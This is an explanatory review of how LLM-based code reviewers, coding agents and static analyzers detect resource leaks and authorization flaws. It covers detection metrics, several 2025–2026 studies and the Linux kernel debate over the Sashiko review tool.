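# How well LLM code reviewers detect resource leaks and privilege escalation

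## The two weakness classes and how detection is scored

Code review means reading source code to find defects, ideally before the software goes into use. Programmers review one another's code, and for decades they have also used programs that check it against fixed rules. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. An LLM code reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger tool, that reads code and reports suspected defects. Researchers took up the idea quickly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) collected 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025, 106 of them from 2024.

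Resource defects and access defects both directly affect whether a software component is safe to run. Resource defects waste memory, files or computing time, while access defects let somebody reach data or functions they should not. Finding them takes different knowledge, so a reviewer that does well on resource defects may do badly on access defects. Both have standard numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types maintained by the non-profit MITRE.

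### Resource leaks and uncontrolled consumption

A program written in C has to request memory explicitly and free it explicitly. This function reads a header of fixed size from a file:

```c
char *read_header(int fd) {
    char *buf = malloc(HEADER_SIZE);
    if (buf == NULL)
        return NULL;
    if (read(fd, buf, HEADER_SIZE) != HEADER_SIZE)
        return NULL;      /* buf is never freed on this path */
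    return buf;
}
```

If the file is shorter than expected, the function exits at the second `return NULL`, and the program loses its only pointer to the buffer. The memory stays reserved until the program exits, and each additional short file leaks another block. Adding `free(buf);` before that return fixes the leak.

MITRE's *CWE-401*, the catalogue's entry for memory leaks, has a very similar example. CWE-401 is a special case of CWE-772, which covers any resource a program acquires but fails to release, such as a file that a Java program opens and never closes. According to MITRE, two common causes are error conditions, as in the function above, and confusion over which part of the program should free the memory. Most leaks only make software unreliable, but an attacker who can trigger one at will may be able to crash the program.

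Leaks in real projects often follow the same pattern over more lines. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. The code allocates a buffer at line 2770, can return early at line 2785, and releases the buffer only at line 2831. The coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed this leak because it relied on the later release, which the code skips when it returns early.

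Code can also exhaust a machine's resources without leaking any. If a web server loads the whole body of each request into memory, one enormous request can bring it down, even if the server always frees the memory afterwards. MITRE classifies the broader problem of uncontrolled resource consumption as CWE-400, and the narrower problem of allocation without a limit as CWE-770. It lists unreleased resources among the causes of exhaustion, so a leak can lead to CWE-400. Reviewers find the other causes harder to judge because someone has to decide how much use is too much.

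### Broken access control

The second example is a route, meaning a piece of a web application that answers requests to a particular kind of address:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get(number)
    return render(invoice)
```

The `@login_required` line blocks anyone who has not logged in, but the route then fetches whichever invoice the URL specifies. A customer whose own invoice is number 5310 can change the number to 5311 and read another customer's invoice. A programmer could fix this by adding a check that the invoice belongs to the caller's account.

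The catalogue has three related numbers for this kind of flaw. MITRE defines CWE-862 as missing authorization, where the software performs no check, and CWE-863 as incorrect authorization, where it performs the check incorrectly. CWE-639, a subtype of CWE-863, covers the case in which a user reaches another user's record by changing its identifier. Security researchers usually call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and MITRE illustrates it with an invoice query much like the one above. The labels overlap in practice. The invoice route checks login but not ownership, so it could reasonably be classed as either CWE-862 or CWE-639. Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, uses IDOR to describe how the attacker gets in and identifies the missing check as the reason the attack works.

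The usual result is privilege escalation, gaining access beyond what was granted. It is horizontal when a customer reads the invoice of another customer with the same privileges, and vertical when a user gains an administrator's powers. In Kaur's set of 84 confirmed flaws, 11.9% were vertical. Of all 84, 41.7% let an attacker change, delete or trigger something belonging to another user, not just read it. At Mozilla, one flaw let an attacker delete a victim's account by sending the victim's email address from the attacker's own session. Kaur drew the sample from the most upvoted public reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for vulnerability reports, so these shares may not hold for software in general.

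Missing authorization ranked fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier. Escalation can also begin with a program or account that has more privilege than it should. CWE-266 (incorrect privilege assignment) and CWE-269 (improper privilege management) cover that problem, and both appear on MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* list of weaknesses just outside the top 25.

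### A universal rule and a local policy

The leak breaks a rule that holds in every program: code must release whatever it acquires. A reviewer can see that `read_header` loses a buffer without knowing what the function is for. The invoice route breaks a policy specific to one application. In *ABSENTIA*, a study of access-control flaws in web applications, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. They write the policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. The route's code does not contain that relation, so a reviewer has to infer it from the rest of the application, for example from the fact that each invoice record has an owning account.

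Whether a check is missing also depends on the rest of the application. The invoice route is harmless if another layer already restricts every query to the caller's own records, and a reviewer who reads only the route cannot tell whether one does.

Leaks have a milder version of both difficulties. Projects often wrap memory allocation in their own functions, such as `nlmsg_new` in one of Li and colleagues' examples, and a reviewer who does not recognise the wrapper will not notice that anything needs releasing. A different function may also be responsible for the release. Claude Code reported a leak in `create_cache`, which does return early without freeing what it allocated, but its caller cleans up afterwards. Applying the universal rule that resources must be released therefore still takes knowledge of the project. A reviewer can, however, determine from the code whether a program frees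 a buffer, while the decision about who may read an invoice may never have been written down.

MITRE's ratings of how well static analysis detects each weakness mostly fit this account. MITRE rates detection "High" for memory leaks. It rates detection "Limited" for missing authorization because tools struggle with custom authorization schemes and because some functions are open to everyone and need no check. The exception is CWE-639, which MITRE also rates "High". The explanation beside that rating repeats, word for word, the general description of data-flow analysis given under memory leaks, and it does not mention ownership. The "Limited" rating deserves more trust because the reasons given for it are specific to authorization.

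Both classes matter beyond security because an operator wants to know how much memory, computing time or money any component uses, and what permissions, data or resources it can obtain. A leak makes a component's resource use grow with time or with the number of errors it meets, so a short trial may not reveal it. An authorization flaw widens what can be obtained. The invoice application can read every invoice in its database, so the missing check lets any customer read them too. Each weakness can also lead to the other. MITRE notes that some software "fails open" when resources run out, dropping its protections, and an intruder who gets past a missing check can go on to consume resources. The two classes don't cover every problem with resource use or access, because a component can use a lot of resources without leaking, and can hold permissions it doesn't need while checking every request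 properly.

### Static analyzers, single prompts and coding agents

A static analyzer uses fixed rules to look for defects without running the code. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries over it. Semgrep matches patterns against the program's syntax tree, a structured form of the source text. SpotBugs examines compiled Java, and the Clang Static Analyzer tracks the program's state along feasible paths through C and C++ code. This approach suits leaks because a rule can check for a path from an allocation to the end of a function with no release in between. Static analyzers give the same answer on every run and involve no model fees. But someone has to write the rules first, and nobody can write one in advance for an ownership policy unique to a single application.

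The simplest LLM reviewer is a single prompt that gives the model one function, or the few lines that a change touched, and asks whether the code is vulnerable. Kaniewski and colleagues found that researchers most often frame detection this way, as a classification problem. The model has only the prompt to work from, so it can't check code elsewhere, such as a caller that frees a buffer or a layer that filters invoices. Li and colleagues left prompt-only methods out of their comparison because verdicts on isolated functions do not show how many false warnings a method would raise across a whole repository.

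A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that can search files and run commands over many steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agents opened source files, searched them for likely allocation functions and followed what they found. Over 24 projects and modules, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 made 2,702 such tool calls, and Codex with GPT-5.4 made 1,415. An agent can therefore fetch context that a single prompt lacks. But it also chooses what to read, and it can stop early without recording what it skipped. This matters in large applications, such as those Duarte and colleagues tested, which had a median of 220 routes and a maximum of 999. Some researchers respond by directing agents through the code in a set order, and others combine a language model with a static analyzer.

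### Recall, precision and the base rate

Suppose an application has 1,000 routes and 10 of them lack a check they need. If a reviewer catches 90% of the flawed routes and wrongly flags 12% of the 990 sound ones, it makes 9 true reports and about 119 false ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real defects that the reviewer reports | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of the reviewer's reports that are real defects | 9 of 128, or about 7% |
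| False discovery rate | Share of the reviewer's reports that are wrong (one minus precision) | 119 of 128, or about 93% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound code that the reviewer wrongly flags | 119 of 990, or 12% |

The last two are easy to confuse. A tool could have a false-positive rate of 12% even though 93% of its warnings were wrong.

What separates the two figures is the base rate, the share of code that is flawed to begin with. Call that share p, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Out of N routes, pN are flawed and the reviewer reports RpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are sound and it flags F(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true reports by all reports, N cancels:

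precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

When defects are rare, precision depends mostly on F. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from about 7% to about 8%. At 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.9%, or nine false alarms in 990 sound routes, for half of the reports to be real.

The formula also shows why precision on a benchmark can mislead. Duarte and colleagues ran their system with the model Claude Sonnet-5 on the Python part of the OWASP Benchmark, a synthetic test suite, to find injection flaws, in which a user's input alters a command or a database query. Recall was 95% and the false-positive rate was 14%. Of the 677 cases, 240 were flawed, or about 35%, and at that base rate the formula gives a precision of roughly 79%. The base rate in a working application should be far lower. If 1% of the code were flawed, the same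 recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 6%. Both precision figures are approximate because the published rates are averages over several categories of flaw, and either rate may differ on real code.

A reviewer can get perfect recall by flagging everything. In a paired test, the reviewer sees a vulnerable version of the code and the repaired version, and gets credit only for flagging the vulnerable one and not the repaired one. A reviewer that flags everything therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random with equal odds on each version gets 50% recall but only 25% on the pairs. Duarte and colleagues built their benchmark for this kind of test, using the code before and after the fix for 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws. Each pair tests for only one known flaw, and the repaired version may contain others that nobody has found, so a paired score can't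 be used as a measure of precision.

LLM reviewers are also harder to score because their answers can vary between runs. Duarte and colleagues ran their system, this time with the model MiniMax-2.5, five times on each of eight smaller applications. Average recall was 68% for a single run, 75% when a flaw counted as found if any of the five runs reported it, and 50% when all five had to report it. A recall figure from one run could plausibly have been several points higher or lower.

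### Unknown defects and training exposure

Researchers need a list of the real defects to compute recall, and they have to decide whether each report is right to compute precision. No real project comes with a complete list, so they use two imperfect kinds of test.

In the first approach, researchers take a project with a known defect and check whether the reviewer reports it. They must decide what counts as a match. Duarte and colleagues first kept only reports that pointed to an affected file or route, which left 66 of the 6,398 that Semgrep made on their 30 vulnerable versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, then compared the remaining reports with a description of the known flaw. A security researcher repeated 85 of these judgments and agreed with 81.

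Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it involved a file known to be vulnerable but did not match the known defect. They acknowledge that some of these warnings could be real, undiscovered defects, but they think most are not, given how often the tools are wrong elsewhere. Precision measured this way is therefore probably somewhat too low, and the error is largest for reviewers that can find new defects.

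In the second kind of test, researchers run a reviewer on current software and check its reports. Li and colleagues sampled up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and calculated a sampled false discovery rate, the share of sampled warnings that were false. Checking a warning by hand can mean tracing data across an entire project, so they had Codex label the warnings as real or false. They then checked 621 of the labels themselves and found about 94% correct. That is reassuring, but Codex was also one of the tools under test, so I would put less weight on small differences between it and the other tools. Model and human judgments also differed in an audited sample of reports from Duarte and colleagues' system, where a verifier using Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 50% and a human expert who read the same code confirmed 42%.

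On current software, however, nobody knows how many defects the reviewer missed, so these tests cannot measure recall. The false-positive rate is even harder to measure because it requires code that somebody has certified as sound, which synthetic suites such as the OWASP Benchmark provide but real applications do not. As a result, studies seldom measure all the quantities in the base-rate formula on the same code. Comparing studies is harder still because researchers frequently use their own datasets, metrics and ways of splitting the data, as Kaniewski and colleagues found.

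Tests on known defects have another weakness, which inflates recall. The public text and code used to train language models usually include material about a published vulnerability, such as the advisory, the commit that fixed it and perhaps a blog post. A model trained on this material may recognise the defect without being able to find a new one like it. The paired test offers little protection, because a model that has memorised the fix may also have memorised which version is the repaired one.

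Researchers can reduce the risk by using defects disclosed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The flaws in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark became public on or after 3 July 2025. The model family that includes MiniMax-2.5 has a documented cutoff of June 2025, but the developer gives no date for MiniMax-2.5 itself, and Duarte and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it saw the flaws.

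Li and colleagues drew their 265 known defects from three published benchmarks, where training exposure is a greater concern. They switched off the agents' internet search, which stops an agent from looking up an advisory during the test but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Their tests on current software are better protected because 21 of the 24 projects and modules used versions newer than the August 2025 cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although a new version of an old project is still largely old code. These tests measure false warnings, so the recall figures do not benefit. How much training exposure raises recall in either study is unknown.

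## Three views on relying on LLM reviewers

People on every side accept that LLM code reviewers find real defects, but they disagree about how much authority to give these tools. Some developers want an LLM to review every change before anyone merges it. Others want the model only to suggest possible defects, with a fixed procedure to select what it reads or check its claims. A third group worries most about the already busy people who have to check the reports.

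### A standard step in code review

The fullest public argument took place among developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They email proposed changes, called patches, to public lists, where other developers review them before a maintainer merges them. On 17 March 2026, Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, an LLM reviewer for these patches, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026). Google supplies the computing. At launch, Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Its project page lists security audits and low-level resource management among its tasks, so privilege escalation and resource leaks are both within its scope.

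The case for using such a tool routinely starts with the bugs that human reviewers miss. Sashiko's developers tested it on bugs that had all passed human review and were fixed only after they reached the kernel. They report in its README that it found about half of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a discussion of Lorenzo Stoakes's patch series *mm/huge_memory: refactor zap_huge_pmd()* (2026), Gushchin hoped that Sashiko would catch mechanical bugs so that maintainers could eventually think about a patch's direction instead of checking every `goto` in its error-handling paths. Kernel code often uses `goto` to jump to the lines that release memory after an error, so a wrong jump can cause the same kind of leak as the one in `read_header`. Gushchin also described a hypothetical reviewer that finds every bug with a "false positive rate" of 20%, presumably meaning that a fifth of its reports are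 wrong, and called that "pretty attractive".

Andrew Morton, then the maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, went further. Half a day after Morton merged Stoakes's series, Sashiko reported possible problems with it. Morton decided to hold future patches back until Sashiko had reviewed them, and not to merge them "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". Morton (2026) defended this on 23 March by citing "Rule #1", which is not to add bugs. Morton argued that if half of a tool's reports are right, people should take the time to check them, and that if checking slows everyone down, so that the kernel takes in less code with fewer bugs, that is a good trade.

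Some kernel developers also dispute that Sashiko adds to their work. One wrote in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (2026) that it was reducing their own workload, and that they therefore preferred it to syzbot, an automated tester that reports kernel bugs. In July, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called AI a tool and "clearly a useful one" during a further dispute over Sashiko, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. By October, the kernel project was using Meta's AI for code reviews, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

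### A model proposes and a fixed procedure decides

Researchers who work on access control tend to trust a model working alone less. Duarte and colleagues accept that a language model can infer what a route should allow, but argue that it lacks a procedure for covering a whole application and a standard to judge by. A model asked only whether code looks wrong tends to rely on surface features. Their system, ABSENTIA, therefore first maps the application's routes, then has an agent state what each route should guarantee before looking for a violation. Each finding must describe a request that would break the guarantee, so the maintainer has a specific claim to check.

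Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, are more concerned with the verdict. They point out that a model can accept code that only looks like a check, such as a permission test that approves every caller. In their system, FLINT, the model may flag any data access as needing protection, but only a separate program that traces values through the code can clear it. They chose this rule because a wrong dismissal hides a flaw, whereas a wrong accusation only adds one more report. They criticise other combined tools for treating the model's dismissals as final, which they consider backwards for authorization.

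The company behind Semgrep sells a combination of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection* (Moxon, 2025) argues that few security teams have time to write rules for each application's own logic. A model can infer a developer's intent from names and comments, but not reliably. Moxon cites a test by the security researcher Sean Heelan in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, found a known flaw in only 8 of 100 runs. In Semgrep's product, the fixed engine lists the routes and traces user input to database queries, and the model works from those results.

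Moxon's reasoning supports the argument better than the figures do. Moxon first says that 88% of the IDORs Claude Code reported were false, which implies a precision of 12%, but then gives its precision as 22%. Moxon doesn't name the underlying model for either figure. The 61% precision claimed for Semgrep's product comes from one customer's code, whereas Semgrep's own researchers produced the Claude Code figure. The gap in precision could therefore be due to differences in the code or in who judged the reports.

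Fixed procedures also have limits. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that if their mapping stage misses a route, no later stage will examine it. Yang and colleagues' verifier cannot decide every claim, so FLINT leaves some findings as leads. Someone also has to design a procedure for each kind of defect. A program that verifies ownership checks does not detect leaks, while a general reviewer such as Sashiko can comment on anything in a patch.

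### Reviewers' time as the scarce resource

Stoakes, one of the main reviewers of the kernel's memory-management code, thanked Gushchin in a message of 18 March, the day after Sashiko's launch. Stoakes credited the tool with finding several real bugs in a recent patch series, and put the ratio of noise to signal at "maybe 50/50". Stoakes had also noticed that models did worse on more "creative" tasks and better when confined to a problem domain, which fits the case for fixed procedures.

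Stoakes objected to Morton's condition for merging. Stoakes had just revised three series during a 13-hour day, and Sashiko had failed to apply two of them, although both applied to the memory-management tree. Morton had said that such series would have to wait. More seriously, authors would have to answer every comment, including the wrong ones, and it can take an expert to recognize that a complicated comment is wrong. A model can produce such comments indefinitely, and running it again may produce new ones, so a patch might never be finished. Stoakes also feared that a newcomer would keep rewriting a patch to satisfy mistaken comments until a human reviewer stepped in. Stoakes added that human reviewers who stay with the project become more accurate, and that none in memory management was wrong anywhere near half the time.

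This review time comes from a small group. Stoakes counted the review tags on the commits that Morton had handled since kernel version 6.15. Of the commits with at least one tag, David Hildenbrand had approved 21% and Stoakes 16%, and Stoakes had cut back sharply for a couple of months, partly because of burnout. AI-written patches take up the same people's time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who left because of the time lost to poor AI-written patches.

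Other developers shared the objection. Hildenbrand found something useful in Sashiko's output "every now and then", but wanted it to report only serious regressions, and only when it was extremely sure. Falcato (2026) asked why AI review should be compulsory when review by the human experts was not, and wanted Sashiko to stay optional unless it was better than the maintainers. Mike Rapoport extended Morton's trade-off to human review, arguing that if fewer bugs justify waiting for Sashiko, they also justify waiting for a human reviewer, who can judge whether code will be maintainable. By Rapoport's count, 13% of memory-management commits in version 6.19 had no review tag, excluding one component with a single main developer.

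Morton answered with figures from a search for emails in which he had pointed authors to Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases the author replied that the patch needed changes, in 2 that it did not, and in 1 the answer was unclear. A few more authors said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 had not replied. Morton called this "a really high hit rate". Stoakes included ten of the unanswered emails, which made the rate 22 out of 35, or about 63%, and pointed out that a review counted as a hit if even one of its comments was right.

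That last point explains much of the disagreement. If each comment has a probability q of being right, and comments are independent, a review with k comments contains at least one correct comment with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 50%, the chance of at least one useful comment is 75% for two comments and about 88% for three. Comments in the same review are probably not fully independent, but the formula shows how Morton could find nearly every review useful while Stoakes found half the comments worthless. Morton's sample also includes only reviews he chose to raise with authors, who had a reason to agree with him because he decides whether to merge their work.

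Even a correct comment can add to an author's burden. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by Exelbierd of Microsoft, sorts 466 findings from Sashiko's reviews of memory-management patches. About 9% of the findings described bugs that were already in the surrounding code. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. Exelbierd found that reviews almost never repeated the same finding. The sorting relied on phrases in the text and did not test whether a finding was correct.

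Readers of LWN, a Linux news site, also joined the dispute. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pm215 (2026) argued that correcting a human reviewer teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false report is "pure loss". pm215 also recalled an article by the creators of Coverity, a commercial static analyzer, who aimed to keep false reports below 20% and considered anything above 30% bad. Once users distrust a tool, they ignore its true reports too. Another reader replied that a wrong report can still show where code needs an explanatory comment. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), a reader called iabervon suggested that a convincing but false report could do more harm by leading a developer to add a bug while "fixing" sound code. Paf, who uses Sashiko, thought this concern was overblown, having never seen the tool give a confident but wrong report that code needed fixing.

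By then the practical disagreement had narrowed. Gushchin thought authors could reasonably be required to address critical and high-severity findings, but not everything a model raises. Stoakes proposed that sub-maintainers, who look after parts of the memory-management code, should decide which of those findings deserved attention, and asked for a tick or cross to mark comments right or wrong. Stoakes told Gushchin that the objection was to a rule announced without consultation, not to the tool. On 30 March Morton stopped pressing one developer who already used Sashiko extensively. *A new era for memory-management maintainership* (LWN, 2026) reports that three weeks later Morton announced plans to step back from the role, which left the subsystem's future process partly to others.

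### Where the views part

People who favour fixed procedures differ on why agents miss defects. Duarte and colleagues emphasise code that agents never read, while Yang and colleagues emphasise code that they read but misjudge. An agent that skips routes needs a list to work through, but one that reads a faulty check and accepts it needs a better model or an independent verifier. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving a model the flawed code directly and seeing whether it reports the flaw.

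Another open question is how many false reports come with each true one. At a precision of P, someone has to check an average of 1/P reports to find one real defect, which is two reports at 50% and more than eight at 12%. Morton believes that avoiding a kernel bug is easily worth two checks. Stoakes considers what the reviewer would otherwise have done with that time, such as assessing a patch's design. They could agree on the precision and still disagree about the rule. Anyone answering this question also has to specify whether they are counting comments or whole reviews, and whether they include minor findings.

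The kernel debate barely touches on whether anyone can judge excessive resource use by reading code; Gushchin's example of error-handling paths concerns leaks. A reader can see that a loop has no limit, but how much memory the program then uses depends on its inputs, and whether that is too much depends on the machine and the operator's budget. Source code often contains none of this information. Someone who wants a fixed procedure for deciding could have a model propose an input likely to use a lot of resources and then measure the program as it runs, but that goes beyond reading code.

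Finally, the three views compare LLM reviewers with different human baselines. Sashiko's test set contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, so the human score is zero by construction. Sashiko's developers suggest in the README that this puts it "in some sense" already above human level, but the test cannot measure how many of the bugs that people do catch Sashiko would miss. Falcato compares LLM reviewers with expert maintainers, a much higher standard. For the commits in Rapoport's count that nobody reviewed, the alternative to an LLM reviewer may be no review. A team deciding whether to add an LLM reviewer to its existing process would learn most from comparing human reviewers who have the LLM's reports with human reviewers who do not, given the same total time.

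## Coding agents and static analyzers on resource leaks

In the most direct comparison, static analysis found far fewer leaks than coding agents did. Of 100 known leaks in Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code found 85, Codex found 73 and the static analyzer CodeQL found 8. The CodeQL result is surprising because a leak breaks a rule that holds in every program, so static analyzers ought to be good at finding leaks.

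### Recall on 100 known leaks

Half of the 100 cases were memory leaks in C and C++ (CWE-401) from ReposVul, a collection assembled automatically from public vulnerability records. The other half were Java resource leaks (CWE-772) from JLeaks, a collection of leaks validated by hand. Li and colleagues then checked the selected cases themselves.

Codex, using GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, each ran once with a prompt that named the type of weakness to look for. The static analyzers used their existing rules for those weaknesses. A leak counted as found if the tool reported the program point the researchers had labelled vulnerable. Any other warning in a file with a known leak counted as a false positive.

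| Reviewer | C/C++ leaks found (of 50) | Java leaks found (of 50) | Java warnings | Java precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 34 (68%) | 39 (78%) | 75 | 52% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) | 107 | 42% |
| CodeQL | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 10 | 50% |
| SpotBugs | Java only | 3 (6%) | 4 | 75% |

Semgrep was not tested on the Java leaks because it had no rules for that weakness. In an earlier version of the study, it found none of the 40 memory leaks from the Linux kernel.

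The gap between the agents and the analyzers is far too large to be chance. The gap between the two agents is less certain. Claude Code led Codex by six leaks out of 50 in both languages, but either lead on its own could be chance. On the Java leaks, Claude Code also gave 32 more warnings than Codex to match those six additional known leaks, which is fewer than one match for every five extra warnings.

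Every file in this test contains a known leak, so the precision figures do not carry over to ordinary code. SpotBugs has the highest precision, but it issued only four warnings.

Leaks were also among the easier defects for the agents. Codex found 57% of the other 105 Java defects in the study, and Claude Code found 78%. Most of these defects let an attacker's input reach a file path, a command or a web page.

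### Allocation functions that reviewers do not recognise

Li and colleagues examine two of the missed leaks, which have quite different causes. In one, the memory comes from `nlmsg_new`, the allocation wrapper mentioned earlier, which is called in a file of more than 17,000 lines. An agent that searches the file for names containing "alloc" will not find `nlmsg_new`, and it is unlikely to read the whole file.

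The earlier version of the study describes the same problem in CodeQL. A kernel function obtains a network buffer from `dev_alloc_skb`, tests a condition and returns without releasing the buffer. This is the same mistake as in `read_header`, but CodeQL's built-in rules cover standard functions such as `malloc` and `calloc`, so the query does not identify the call as an allocation and misses the leak. A developer has to specify that `dev_alloc_skb` allocates memory and list the functions that release it, which requires knowing both the kernel and CodeQL's query language.

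The other miss examined in detail is the ImageMagick leak described earlier, in which an early return skips a later release. Claude Code identified the buffer, `compressed_pixels`, and the line that frees it, but misjudged the order in which the lines run. A list of allocation functions would not have corrected that mistake.

To see how much unfamiliar functions affected the results, Li and colleagues repeated the C and C++ leak test after supplying each project's own allocation and release functions. They left out Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer, whose leak checks are hard-coded for particular functions and patterns.

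| Reviewer | Recall without the list | Recall with the list | Missed leaks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 68% | 90% | 16, then 5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 96% | 10, then 2 |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% | 47, then 22 |

The list removed about two-thirds of Codex's misses, four-fifths of Claude Code's and half of CodeQL's. So once the agents knew which calls mattered, they could follow the code well enough to find most of the leaks they had missed. CodeQL, a conventional analyzer with no language model, came within 12 points of Codex when CodeQL had the list and Codex did not.

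The experiment's results look better than those of everyday use would, for two reasons. The list tells an agent what to search for as well as what the functions do, so some of the gain may come from finding the right part of a long file. The list was also complete and correct, and in everyday use somebody has to identify the functions on it. *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single large project may define hundreds of its own memory functions.

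Many of the 22 leaks that CodeQL still missed involve memory stored inside a larger structure. A simplified case looks like this:

```c
dev->buf = malloc(BUF_SIZE);
if (start(dev) < 0)
    return -1;          /* dev->buf is still allocated */
```

CodeQL's standard leak queries mainly track memory that a function holds in a local variable. Once the program stores the pointer in a field such as `dev->buf`, the queries treat other code as responsible for freeing it. This is often correct, as with `create_cache`, which Claude Code wrongly reported as leaking. That function stores its allocation in a field, and its caller cleans up. The rule avoids such false alarms, but it also makes CodeQL miss real leaks, where the pointer is stored in a field and nothing frees it. A reviewer has to read the caller to tell the two cases apart.

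### Long files and unread code

File length itself seems to matter. Li and colleagues compared the files where each tool found a defect with those where it missed one, and both agents' misses tended to be in longer files. INFERROI, a specialised tool that analyses a graph of the program's possible paths instead of the raw text, showed no such pattern.

This comparison covers several types of weakness and cannot isolate file length as the cause, since long files also tend to have more branches and more project-specific functions. The `nlmsg_new` leak involved an unfamiliar function in a very long file, so either could explain the miss.

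*WitnessGym* (2026) provides a more controlled test, though of a different task, which is writing a test case that triggers a bug. It compares 400 cases of a single bug type, a reversed condition, divided evenly by the length of the execution context. With a longer context, an agent has to reconstruct more setup and intermediate steps to reach the bug. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 80% of the cases with short contexts and 52% of those with long ones. The success rate of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was 36 percentage points lower on the long ones. Since the bug type stayed the same, context length is a more plausible cause of the drop here than in the leak study.

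*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, includes some evidence in the other direction. In one test, models judged single functions and did better on those of 90 lines or more than on those under 30. The two findings are compatible, because a very short function shown alone may not contain enough information to judge it, and 90 lines still fit comfortably in a prompt. In a file of 17,000 lines, however, an agent has to decide which parts to read.

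The effect of that choice is clearest in *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects fixed over 18 months. When an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna audited each project in one session, it made 65 reports in total and found 0.9% of the bugs. Splitting the projects into 740 small groups of files, each with its own session, raised recall to 5.8% with a minimal prompt and to 7.6% with the files' contents and background on the project added. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 0.6% to 7.9%.

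All three languages release memory automatically, so the benchmark contains no C-style memory leaks. But an agent that never opens a file will miss any resource leak in it, just as it would miss any other bug. Splitting up the work also costs more. Across the 20 projects, GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose from $1 to $15, and Claude Sonnet 5's from $94 to $421.

### False reports in current projects

Li and colleagues also looked for leaks in six current code bases. Three are in C or C++ (the Linux kernel's sound code, its memory-management code, and ImageMagick), and the others are the Java libraries sql2o, RxJava and jsoup. The table gives the number of warnings and how many were false.

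| Reviewer | C/C++ warnings | False | Java warnings | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11 | 2 (18%) | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 6 (86%) | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| CodeQL | 141 | 126 (89%) | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| Semgrep | 37 | 37 (100%) | No leak rules | – |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | – | C/C++ only | – |
| SpotBugs | Java only | – | 0 | – |

In total, 3 of Codex's 17 leak warnings were false, compared with 19 of Claude Code's 28. These samples are small. If the warnings were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the false discovery rates would be about 4% to 43% for Codex and 48% to 84% for Claude Code. Codex is therefore probably more precise on leaks, but its actual false discovery rate could easily be twice the measured one. If one more of its six Java warnings had been false, its rate in Java would have doubled from 17% to 33%.

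Claude Code found more of the known leaks, but Codex reported more real leaks in current code, 14 compared with 9. Li and colleagues observe that Claude Code tends to report a suspicious place before it has fully checked the data structures and paths involved. This does less harm in a file known to contain a leak, because a suspicion there is more likely to be right than in ordinary code. Across all 24 projects and modules, Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21. Claude Code made more calls in total, but its ratio was lower because it issued many more warnings.

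Codex labelled all these warnings, including its own. For each tool and project, Li and colleagues checked up to five warnings that Codex had labelled real and up to five that it had labelled false. The agents made so few leak warnings that the sample included all 17 of Codex's and 27 of Claude Code's 28. However, the 94% agreement between people and Codex is for all tools and weaknesses combined, so the error rate for leaks alone could be higher. People who check an existing label may also lean towards accepting it.

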